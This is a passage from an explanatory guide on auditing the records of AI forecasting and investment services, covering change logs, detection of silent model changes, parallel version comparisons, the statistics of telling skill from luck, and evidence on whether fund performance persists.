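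The analogy fails in several ways. Halyard's company replaces the model at every major update, so a strict reading of the first test would produce ten separate records, even if two consecutive versions gave almost identical forecasts. "Substantially all" has no clear meaning for weights, because a small change to them can greatly alter some answers and leave others unchanged. A supplier can sell the same model to fifty companies, all of which could claim its record, whereas a manager can work for only one firm at a time. An outside auditor usually can't inspect the weights or the prompts.

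A company can run two versions of Halyard side by side and compare their forecasts, but nobody can employ the same manager at both the old firm and the new one to compare the decisions. An auditor of an AI service can therefore rely less on which parts changed and more on how much the forecasts changed.

### A dated change log

The auditor starts with a log of every known change. Strictly speaking, any edit to a prompt creates a new version, so minor changes get a decimal version number.

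| Date | Change | How the auditor learned of it | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | New underlying model | Notice from the company | 10.0 |
| February 3 | Additional news source | Notice from the company | 10.1 |
| March 20 | Shorter standing instructions | Test answers shifted; the company explained on April 2 | 10.2 |

The log must record the model's exact identifier. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that only 14 percent of references to closed commercial models specified an exact version. The rest gave a name such as "GPT-4", which has covered several models. About a third of the papers that used a closed model used at least one that its owner had since shut down.

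These shutdowns also limit how long any version's record can be. According to Dong and colleagues, Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 after 13 months, and OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for retirement on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. OpenAI stopped offering the GPT-4.5 preview to developers in July 2025, less than five months after its release and three months before GPT-4.5 led the AI systems on ForecastBench.

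Published evaluations have the same problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found that a third of the biomedical papers citing Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

A supplier's deadline can force Halyard's company to rush an update. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined public code changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers made an estimated 82 percent of the replacements after the shutdown date, and the median replacement came 39 days late. Some of the applications were probably not in active use, but reviewers judged that 40 percent of the late changes repaired something broken. Only 4.5 percent of developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned a set of tests.

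Longer notice seems to help developers make replacements on time. With 60 to 114 days' notice for Anthropic's models, developers made 89 percent of the replacements late. With a year's notice for an OpenAI service, they made 13 percent late. The comparison isn't perfect, because replacing that service meant rewriting code rather than just changing a model's name, which may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

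After its model was retired, one application for identifying dog breeds hid the resulting error and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A forecasting service could fail the same way by answering 50 percent to every question, so the auditor should look for sudden runs of identical answers.

### Probe questions for unannounced changes

The log is complete only if the company reports every change, and the company may not know about all of them. Three times in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

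An auditor can look for such changes by sending the same probe questions repeatedly. A well-known early study compared how different versions of ChatGPT answered several sets of test problems in 2023. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that those versions were publicly known to differ, and that repeating such tests regularly is expensive. One volunteer project ran them four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

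Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and some services reveal the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. They then compared the average for each token across two sets of replies:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average for token i in the first set − average for token i in the second set|

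If the average for one token moves from −0.4 to −0.6 and the average for another moves from −1.6 to −1.2, S is (0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 2, or 0.3. The values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the auditor needs to know how large S gets by chance. The auditor can estimate this with a permutation test, which pools the replies, divides them at random many times and counts how often the random groups differ by at least as much as the original ones. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

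Over more than four months in 2025, the researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. None involved OpenAI's 19 services. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same.

No provider confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 alerts may not reflect changes in forecasting skill.

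A finished product such as Halyard would probably not reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the replies. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two replies, because even a tiny change to the model can then alter how often each appears. The method costs a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that used only text. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a standard statistical test to compare larger samples of text, and can also detect a change in the share of questions that a service sends to each of several models.

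The auditor also wants to know whether Halyard's forecasts have changed. The auditor can invent 40 cases, such as a party that leads by four points a week before an election, and ask the service for a probability on each case five times a week. News should have little effect on the answers. If answers to the same case differ by 2 percentage points on average within a week, and answers from consecutive weeks suddenly differ by 7, the service has probably changed.

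Audits that repeat questions to detect drift have to keep the questions in the same order. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had five chatbots score the same list of items twice a day for 30 days. Scores from different days differed more than scores from the same day, even for actions that presidents had taken years earlier, probably because the order of the list changed each day. Waiting a month changed the scores less than switching to another chatbot.

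If the probes detect a change, the auditor logs a new version from that date. The old version is usually gone by then, so the auditor cannot compare the two directly and should keep their track records separate, as provision 1.A.33 requires after a break.

### Running old and new versions in parallel

For an announced update, the auditor sends the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day. The company must agree to keep the old version running long enough for this. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and its *Model deprecations* page also gives the earliest possible retirement date for current models, such as October 7, 2027 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The auditor has to collect both sets of forecasts before the shutdown, but the outcomes can come later.

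Using the same questions removes most of the effect of luck and difficulty. It also solves the problem of a company that updates after a bad run, because both versions face the same events. If the old version forecasts p, the new version forecasts q and the outcome is o, the difference between their Brier scores on that question is:

(q − o)² − (p − o)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2o)

The difference is zero when the forecasts agree, no matter how hard the question was. Since the second bracket always lies between −2 and 2, if two versions' forecasts differ by 3 percentage points on average, their Brier scores can't differ by more than 0.06. The auditor can calculate this limit before any question resolves, but the actual difference will usually be much smaller.

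Suppose Halyard's auditor decides in advance to link two versions only if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.015 and 0.015. Each parallel run uses 200 questions. The table shows three updates. Negative numbers mean the new version was better.

| Update | Average difference | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
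| Version 7 to 8 | −0.004 | 0.06 | −0.012 to 0.004 | Link |
| Version 8 to 9 | −0.002 | 0.15 | −0.023 to 0.019 | Keep separate |
| Version 9 to 10 | −0.030 | 0.15 | −0.051 to −0.009 | Keep separate |

The interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 × the standard deviation ÷ √200. For versions 7 and 8, that is −0.004 ± 0.008. If the auditor had given each version a different set of 200 questions, and scores varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin would have been about 0.039. Pairing the scores on the same questions makes the comparison almost five times as precise. All these intervals assume the questions are independent, so they are too narrow if many questions depend on the same event.

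The update from version 8 to version 9 had the smallest average difference, but the two versions often disagreed on individual questions. The test can't rule out a difference of 0.02 in either direction, so the lack of a significant difference isn't enough to justify linking the two versions. With the same average and standard deviation, the auditor would need more than 500 questions to bring the interval inside the limits.

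Version 10 is clearly better than version 9, but it still starts a new record. Linking the two records would judge the current system partly on 250 worse forecasts from version 9. The company may advertise the improvement by publishing the result of the parallel run.

Small differences can also add up. If four updates in a row each make Halyard 0.004 worse, each might pass the test, but Halyard would end up 0.016 worse than at the start. The auditor should add up the differences since the linked record began, and start a new record when the total passes 0.015. The standard error of the total also grows with each link. After four links with a standard error of 0.004 each, it is 0.004 × √4, or 0.008.

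Six portfolio recommendations are too few to compare by their returns, but the auditor can compare the portfolios' weights. Suppose the old version recommends 60 percent shares, 30 percent bonds and 10 percent cash for a client, and the new version recommends 45, 40 and 15 for the same client. The weights differ by 15, 10 and 5 points. Half the sum is 15, so the update would move 15 percent of the client's money. By repeating this comparison for every standard client, the auditor can see whether the new version recommends riskier portfolios long before there are enough returns to judge the advice.

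### When learning is part of the service

Halyard's company could object to testing a fixed version because its customers pay for a service that improves, much as investors pay for a manager who learns from mistakes. An auditor who freezes version 7 and tests it for five years would measure a system that nobody uses and whose knowledge gets older every month.

A provider may not run a single fixed version. Chauvin and colleagues note that it could switch to a cheaper model at busy times or send different kinds of question to different models. If Halyard does this, the auditor should sample the system at various times through ordinary accounts and treat the whole arrangement as the version. The same approach works for a system that adds notes on its past mistakes to its own memory. Its method of learning is part of the version, so a new record starts when that method changes, not when the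 system adds a note.

The objection is a good reason to publish the product's record, but the auditor can also measure the improvement directly from the parallel runs, which give a result for each of Halyard's nine updates. If six updates made the product better, one made it worse and two made no detectable difference, a customer learns how often the company's updates help, which the pooled Brier score cannot show. Nine updates are still too few to predict the effect of a tenth with much confidence.

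Some of the improvement may come from the model's supplier. To check, the auditor can also give the questions to the old and new models without Halyard's prompts, tools or data. If Halyard's Brier score improves by 0.030 and the plain model's by 0.026, customers get the full 0.030, but they could have got most of it from any rival that bought the same new model.

This comparison requires the old model to be available. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. These would make a later comparison possible, but an outside auditor could use them only if Anthropic provided access.

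## Telling skill from luck

In late 2024 Metaculus asked forecasters whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the year. Metaculus reports that its professional forecasters correctly valued the company at $3.6 trillion and gave a probability of 72 percent, while the leading bot used $1.2 trillion and gave 3 percent. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot's mistake earned it 124 more points than the professionals on that question.

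Over enough questions, good and bad luck roughly cancel out. An auditor can estimate in advance how many questions or years of returns are needed from the size of the skill and the amount of noise around it.

### Years of investment returns

Suppose a portfolio beats its baseline by an average of m a year, and the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of s. If the years are independent, the average over T years has a standard error of s ÷ √T. The t-statistic divides the average by its standard error:

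t = m ÷ (s ÷ √T) = (m ÷ s) × √T = IR × √T

The information ratio is an adviser's average yearly margin over the baseline divided by the standard deviation of that margin. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic. An adviser with no skill gets a t-statistic beyond 2 in either direction about 5 percent of the time, so economists usually treat 2 as the threshold. An adviser who beats the baseline by an average of 2 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4 points, has an information ratio of 0.5 and takes 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. With a ratio of 0.25, it takes 64 years.

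After 16 years, this adviser still has only a 50 percent chance of passing, because luck is as likely to push the measured ratio below 0.5 as above it. An 80 percent chance requires an expected t-statistic of about 2.8, which is 1.96 for the 5 percent test plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance. Reaching that takes (2.8 ÷ 0.5)², or about 31 years.

Halyard's five years of recommendations would reach t = 2 only if the measured information ratio were about 0.9.

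### Skewed returns

Some strategies earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a great deal, as an insurer does when it sells cover against a crash. An auditor can learn less from two good years of such a strategy than from two good years of one whose gains and losses are evenly spread, because the large loss may not have come yet.

Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, showed how to calculate the track record length that such returns require. The minimum track record length is the number of periods an auditor needs to show that the true Sharpe ratio is above some threshold SR*:

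Minimum length = 1 + [1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) ÷ 4 × SR²] × (z ÷ (SR − SR*))²

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, and z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence. Skewness is negative when the extreme results are mostly losses. Kurtosis is higher when extreme results are more common, and equals 3 for a normal distribution (the bell curve).

López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, calculates how long it takes to show that a strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 2 a year has a true ratio above 1. With normally distributed monthly returns, it takes 3.24 years. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, it takes 4.99 years. With normal returns, switching to daily data shortens the time only to 2.73 years, because daily data improve the estimate of volatility but add almost nothing to the estimate of the average return.

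Another of López de Prado's examples is a fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10. If its returns were normally distributed, an auditor could be 98 percent confident that the true Sharpe ratio was above zero. Given the actual skewness and kurtosis, the confidence is only 91 percent. A third year like the first two would raise it to 95 percent.

Skewness matters less for a weak record, which takes a long time to confirm even with normal returns. Showing that a measured ratio of 0.5 is above zero takes 11.0 years with normal monthly returns and 12.3 years with the skewed ones. These times are shorter than the 16 years above because the formula tests in one direction only. An index of hedge funds that mostly bet on falling prices had a ratio of 0.15 and would need about 122 years.

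### How many forecasts

Forecasts accumulate faster than years do. For each question, the auditor subtracts the system's squared error from the baseline's. The average of these differences is the system's edge. With a standard deviation of s and a true edge of d, the number of independent questions needed for an 80 percent chance of passing a two-sided 5 percent test is:

n = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

If s is 0.15 and d is 0.01, n is 42², or about 1,760 questions.

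An edge of 0.01 is fairly large. A system that always states the true probability has an edge equal to the squared gap between that probability and the baseline's, so an edge of 0.01 means the baseline is wrong by 10 percentage points on every question. If the baseline is wrong by only 5 points, the edge falls to 0.0025. The two forecasts are also closer together, which roughly halves the standard deviation, but the auditor still needs four times as many questions.

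In the Metaculus contest of late 2024, which used log scores, the leading bot scored 8.9 points a question below the professionals over 96 weighted questions. That is like giving 73 percent to an outcome that the professionals gave 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −18.8 to 1, so Metaculus could not rule out that the two were equally good. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 49 points a question, so by the same formula, the contest would have needed about 240 weighted questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 8.9 points.

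### Related questions

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same central bank meeting are not, because one surprise can spoil all ten forecasts. If questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the auditor has to multiply the number of questions by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, this is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, which raises the 1,760 questions to about 6,500. Halyard answers 500 a year, so collecting them would take 13 years and cover 26 versions. The table shows the smallest edge that an auditor would have an 80 percent chance of detecting in Halyard's existing records.

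| Record | Questions | Smallest edge, if independent | Smallest edge, in groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 250 | 0.027 | 0.051 |
| All ten versions | 2,500 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

On ForecastBench, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 and Cassi AI's system beat it by 0.022. An audit of Halyard's current version would probably miss an edge of either size, but an audit of the pooled record would probably detect it.

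Asking more questions about the same events adds little evidence of skill. If the correlation between questions is 0.3, ten questions about one meeting provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand would provide only as much as 3.3. The auditor should spread the questions over more events.

Some events affect far more than ten questions. In a simplified example from Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin toss, which could stand for an election, affects every question in a test. Each event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster says 50 percent every time and gets an average log score of −0.69. A bold forecaster assumes heads and says 67 percent every time. It scores −0.64 on heads and −0.87 on tails, for a worse average of −0.75.

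But if another bold forecaster assumes tails, one of the two will almost certainly win a long test, and the honest forecaster will come second. The winner will have been right only about the coin, no matter how many questions the test contained. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with the forecasts also made at different times, so that a single election can affect only one test. Metaculus gives groups of related questions less weight, which helps when its staff recognize that the questions are related.

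### The best of many attempts

The calculations so far apply to a system that the auditor picked before seeing any results. A company that picks its best strategy afterwards has to pass a harder test. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this that also allows for returns that are not normally distributed. It compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to show. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives the formula for that threshold:

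Threshold = σ × [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all attempts, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose Halyard's company tries 100 unrelated portfolio strategies over the same five years and advertises the best, which has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2. If all 100 were worthless, σ would be about 0.45, as in the earlier backtest example, and the expected best ratio would be 2.53 standard deviations above zero, so the threshold is 1.13. If this strategy had been the company's only attempt, and its returns were normally distributed, the auditor could be 99.5 percent confident that its true ratio was above zero. With a threshold of 1.13 instead of zero, the confidence falls to 56 percent.

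The threshold depends on N, the number of independent attempts. It will be too low if the company understates how many attempts it made, and too high if the hundred strategies are minor variations on five ideas but are counted as a hundred attempts.

### False discovery rates

An auditor examining all available systems wants to know how many have skill, as well as whether the best one does. If all 527 entries on ForecastBench were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better in a two-sided 5 percent test.

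Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated how many of the apparently skilled funds in a large group were just lucky. They studied 2,076 American stock funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2006, and sorted them into funds that beat their benchmarks after costs, funds that fell short, and "zero-alpha" funds whose managers had just enough skill to cover their costs. The method works as follows:

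1. Calculate each fund's abnormal return and its p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme from luck alone).
2. Count the funds with high p-values, such as those above 0.6. Nearly all of these are zero-alpha funds, because truly good and bad funds tend to have p-values close to zero.
3. Scale up the count. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 40 percent of them should be above 0.6. If 30 percent of all funds are above 0.6, then 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75 percent, are zero-alpha funds.
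4. Subtract the lucky ones. In a two-sided 20 percent test, 10 percent of the zero-alpha funds will look significantly good by chance.

Barras and colleagues estimated that 1,565 of the funds, or 75.4 percent, were zero-alpha. About 157 of those should have looked significantly good by luck at the 20 percent level, and 170 of all the funds did. That leaves about a dozen skilled funds, or 0.6 percent of the total, too few to distinguish from none. Another 24.0 percent were truly bad.

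Barras and colleagues found more skilled funds over shorter periods and before expenses. When they split the data into five-year periods, 2.4 percent of the funds had skill. Over the funds' whole lives, adding expenses back raised the share from 0.6 to 9.6 percent, which suggests that most managers who had skill lost their gains to fees.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou argued in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (2019) that the method misses too much skill. In their simulations, some funds truly beat or trailed their benchmarks by 2 percentage points a year, and the method classified 65 percent of them as zero-alpha. Fund returns are so noisy that a good fund often gets an unremarkable p-value, and step 2 then counts it as zero-alpha. The 0.6 percent estimate is therefore stronger evidence that skill is difficult to detect than that it is very rare.

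The method also requires results that are mostly unrelated across funds. Unexplained returns had an average correlation of only 0.08 between pairs of funds. Forecasting bots' results are probably much more correlated. Metaculus found that the top five bots in late 2024 relied mainly on the same two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If those models shared a bias that happened to improve their forecasts that quarter, many bots would look skilled at once.

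### The Fama and French bootstrap

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, dealt with related results by simulating a world in which no fund has any skill. As the economist Cochrane explains in notes on the paper, if average returns differ between funds by more than luck can account for, some of the funds must have skill. Fama and French used 3,156 American stock funds and the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. The technique is called a bootstrap because it builds its simulated histories out of the real data:

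1. Estimate each fund's abnormal return, and subtract it from the fund's return in every month. The fund still has good and bad months, but its average skill is now exactly zero.
2. Draw 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and use the same months for every fund. Funds that rise and fall together in the real data then do so in the simulation as well.
3. Calculate each fund's t-statistic over the drawn months, and rank the funds.
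4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and compare the simulated t-statistics at each rank with the real ones.

The table shows some of the results. The 90th percentile is the level that 90 percent of funds fall below.

| Percentile | Luck only (average simulation) | Real funds, after expenses | Real funds, before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 | −1.72 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
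| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After expenses, the real funds did worse than the simulated, luck-only funds at nearly every rank. Real funds near the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 percent a year, but the simulated funds at that rank had higher t-statistics in 92 percent of the runs, even though they had just enough skill to cover their costs. Only about the top 3 percent of real funds matched the simulated ones.

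Before expenses, the real results were more spread out in both directions than luck could easily explain, so some managers added value and others destroyed it. To estimate how much skill varied, Fama and French repeated the simulation after giving each fund a random amount of true skill. The simulation best matched the real results when true skill had a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, which means that about one manager in six adds more than 1.25 points a year before expenses.

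Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, showed that this method can fail to detect skill even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns. They traced the problem to undersampling, in which a simulation uses fewer months of a fund's returns than the real record contains. A fund with a short history may then have only a handful of months, which can easily produce an extreme t-statistic and so exaggerate how extreme a result luck can produce. Fama and French had expected oversampling of some funds to roughly offset undersampling of others.

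Harvey and Liu found the opposite fault in an earlier bootstrap method by Kosowski and colleagues, which too often indicates skill when no fund has any. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both that method and Fama and French's to British stock funds. Before fees, 95 percent of managers failed to beat luck by the Kosowski method, and all of them failed by the Fama and French method.

An auditor of AI systems can use the same technique, drawing whole groups of related questions instead of months and using the same groups for every system. Given the dispute, the auditor should first add a known amount of skill to some simulated systems and check how often the method detects it.

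### Checking the record every month

A significance test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time if the auditor runs it once, on a date fixed in advance. But a long-running audit usually publishes results as they arrive. If Halyard is exactly as good as the market and the auditor tests the growing record every month for five years, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 60 tests looks significant. With no end date, a false alarm is eventually certain. The company could then advertise that month's result or ask the auditor to end the audit there.

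Sequential tests allow the auditor to look as often as they like. Many of them work like a series of bets. Suppose a skeptic claims that Halyard's expected Brier score is no better than the market's on any question. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and multiplies it after each question by:

1 + 0.5 × (market's squared error − Halyard's squared error)

| Market | Halyard | Outcome | Difference in squared error | Multiplier | Money |
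|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Yes | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 | 1.10 | $1.10 |
| 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05 | 1.025 | $1.13 |
| 70% | 90% | No | 0.49 − 0.81 = −0.32 | 0.84 | $0.95 |

If the skeptic is right, the bets are fair at best, so the auditor will end up with no more than $1 on average, no matter when the betting stops. A theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the money then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If it does, the auditor can reject the skeptic's claim at the 5 percent level, even after checking the total every day.

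The amount of money is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim under test is true. In *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, Henzi and Ziegel (2022) developed e-values for comparing two forecasters' scores and applied them to rain forecasts. Their tests need no assumptions about how the events come about.

Rejecting the skeptic's claim shows only that Halyard had an edge on some questions, and it could still be worse overall. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) provides tests of the average difference in scores up to any date, along with confidence sequences, which are intervals that the auditor can update after every question. A 95 percent confidence sequence has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true average difference at every update, whereas an ordinary 95 percent interval has that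 guarantee only for a single check.

An audit needs more questions if the auditor can check the results at any time. With a true edge of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the bets above would need about 2,000 independent questions for an 80 percent chance of reaching $20. An ordinary one-sided test would need about 1,400, but the auditor could check the results only once. With the bets, an auditor who sees strong evidence early can stop early, which offsets some of the increase.

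The auditor can multiply bets only if each one is fair given the results already known. Ten bets on the same central bank meeting do not meet this condition, but the auditor can treat them as one bet on the average of the ten differences.

### Shrinking the estimate

A customer choosing a system wants to know how good it will be next year. The raw record is usually a poor estimate of this for the systems at the top of a ranking, because most of them were lucky as well as good. The auditor can get a better prediction by moving each system's result part of the way toward the group average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

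Prediction = group average + w × (system's result − group average)

w = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + squared standard error)

Fama and French's figures show how strong the adjustment can be. True skill had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year before expenses, and the average standard error of a fund's measured result was 3.4 points, so the weight w is 1.25² ÷ (1.25² + 3.4²), or 0.12. If a fund beat its benchmark by 5 points a year before expenses, and the group average was zero, the best prediction is 0.12 × 5, or 0.6 points. If the fund charges 1.2 percent a year, its expected return after expenses is 0.6 points below the benchmark.

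Shrinkage also makes it fairer to compare records of different lengths. A bot with a very high average over 50 questions has a large standard error, so its score moves most of the way to the group average, while a bot with a slightly lower average over 300 questions keeps more of its lead. However, the accuracy of the prediction depends on the choice of group, and shrinkage understates an exceptional system's skill until its record grows.

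Shrinkage is also a compromise between judging Halyard's latest version alone and pooling all ten. In the earlier example of a bad update, the first nine versions beat the market by 0.010 and the tenth trailed it by 0.030. If the tenth version's 250 questions come in groups of ten, the standard error is about 0.018. If the versions' true edges have a standard deviation of 0.010, w is 0.23. The predicted edge for the tenth version is then 0.010 − 0.23 × 0.040, or about 0.001, which is roughly level with the market.

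The auditor should still publish the tenth version's own score beside this prediction. If a parallel run has shown that the tenth version clearly differs from the ninth, the auditor should shrink the tenth version's score less toward those of the earlier versions, or not at all.

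## Whether past skill predicts future skill

Even a good estimate of Halyard's skill over the past five years helps a buyer only if that skill lasts. Persistence is economists' term for how well past relative performance predicts later relative performance. Studies have found little persistence among investment newsletters and stock funds, and much more among people who answer forecasting questions.

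### How researchers measure persistence

Suppose an auditor has two years of results for 200 AI investment advisers. The table shows three ways to test whether their first-year results predicted their second-year results.

| Method | What the auditor does | Result if the past predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | Count how many of the first year's best 50 are among the best 50 again | 12 or 13 |
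| Portfolio of past winners | Divide money equally among the first year's best 50 and hold it for the second year | The average adviser's return |
| Correlation | Compare all 200 advisers' results in the two years | About zero |

Rank counts are easy to explain, but they treat an adviser who slips from 50th to 51st as a failure. The portfolio comes closest to answering a buyer's question because it measures the return from choosing advisers by their past record. The correlation uses all the data, including differences among bad advisers that don't matter to buyers.

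The past and future periods being compared must not overlap. If no adviser has any skill, five-year records ending in 2026 and 2027 will still correlate at about 0.8, because they share four of their five years.

Because records are noisy, past results can predict future results poorly even when skill never changes. The expected correlation between records from two separate periods is the correlation between true skill in those periods multiplied by w, the weight used earlier to shrink a result toward the group average. Fama and French's figures for mutual funds gave a w of 0.12, so the expected correlation would be only 0.12 if every manager's skill stayed the same. An auditor would need more than 500 unrelated funds for an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero.

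### Newsletters with good records

*Performance Evaluation with Transactions Data* (Metrick, 1998) tested whether investors could profit by following the newsletters with the best past results. The sample of 153 newsletters mentioned earlier had no survivorship or backfill bias. Superior records were no more common than chance would produce, and buying the past winners' recommendations earned no abnormal return.

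Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) found modest persistence in newsletters' raw returns but none in their abnormal returns. The difference may arise because newsletters tended to recommend shares that had recently done well. Such shares often keep rising for some months, a pattern called momentum, so a newsletter that holds them can do well in two consecutive periods without any insight into particular companies. Persistence may be stronger among the worst newsletters, since Graham and Harvey found that poor performers tended to stay poor.

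Mark Hulbert's data, reported by CBS News, show that investment newsletters in the top tenth for the previous three years went on to earn 9.6 percent a year between 1984 and 2010, while the S&P 500 earned 12.0 percent. Longer records did not help, as the top tenth over five years went on to earn 8.9 percent a year from 1986, against 11.5 percent for the index.

The past winners were probably still a better choice than a newsletter picked at random. The average newsletter trailed the index by 3.7 percentage points a year between 1981 and 2010, while the three-year winners trailed it by 2.4. These figures cover slightly different years and are not adjusted for risk, but they fit the modest persistence that Jaffe and Mahoney found in raw returns.

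### What explained the hot hands of mutual funds

Early research on mutual funds reported "hot hands", meaning that one year's best funds tended to do well the next year. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) tested this on American stock funds from 1962 to 1993. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into tenths by their previous year's return, then followed each tenth for a year. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points a year.

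| Source of the gap | Points a year |
|---|---|
| Size and momentum of the shares the funds held | 4.6 |
| Differences in funds' expenses | 0.7 |
| Differences in trading costs | 1.0 |
| Unexplained | 1.7 |

The unexplained part came mostly from the very worst funds. The best funds had mostly happened to hold shares that had just risen, and those shares kept rising for a while. Funds that deliberately pursued momentum gained nothing, because trading costs used up the profit.

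A fund that charges high fees this year will probably charge high fees next year, and a buyer can read those fees from a price list without an audit. An auditor who finds that AI advisers keep their ranks should therefore check whether fees and investment style explain it before crediting the models.

### The S&P scorecard for 2025

S&P Dow Jones Indices also counts each year how many funds stay near the top. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, found that none of the 505 American stock funds in the top quarter for 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. That is close to the result expected from luck alone, which would keep about two funds there, or (1/4)⁴ = 0.39 percent. If the funds' results were independent, there would be a 14 percent chance of finding none.

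The top half gives larger numbers. Luck would keep (1/2)⁴, or 6.25 percent, of its funds there for four more years.

| Type of fund | In the top half in 2021 | Stayed there through 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 334 | 4.5% |
| Medium-sized companies | 122 | 8.2% |
| Small companies | 246 | 9.8% |
| Companies of several sizes | 244 | 6.6% |
| All American stock funds | 1,010 | 7.9% |

Only one figure in the table, 4.5 percent, is below 6.25 percent. Ganti and colleagues cite it in their summary as evidence that success tends to be luck. It represents 15 funds, compared with the 21 expected by chance, and a difference of that size could easily be random.

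The results also vary widely from year to year. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter for 2023, 29 percent stayed there for the next two years, compared with the 6.25 percent expected by chance. In the previous year's scorecard, the figure was zero.

Only two of the 505 funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in both of the next two years, although about 32 would be expected to by chance. Among large-company funds, 49 percent of the bottom quarter for 2020 to 2022 moved to the top quarter for the next three years, while only 6 percent of the old top quarter stayed there. Much of this happened because funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. Hundreds of managers are unlikely to have gained or lost their ability at once, so the market probably began to favor a different kind of share.

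Poor records did predict closures. Fund companies merged or liquidated 23 percent of the bottom-quarter funds within the following five years, compared with 10 percent of the top quarter. Only 5 percent of the bottom-quarter funds finished the next five years in the bottom quarter again, and another 27 percent had changed their style. Ganti and colleagues describe the higher closure rate as persistence at the bottom, but it mainly shows that companies act on bad records.

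Some other funds did keep their rankings. Among American high-yield bond funds, 47 percent of the top quarter for 2016 to 2020 were in the top quarter again for 2021 to 2025. Steady differences in fees and risk could explain this, because the rankings do not adjust for risk. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard* also found that more European funds stayed in the top half through 2025 than expected by chance.

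### The case against counting winning streaks

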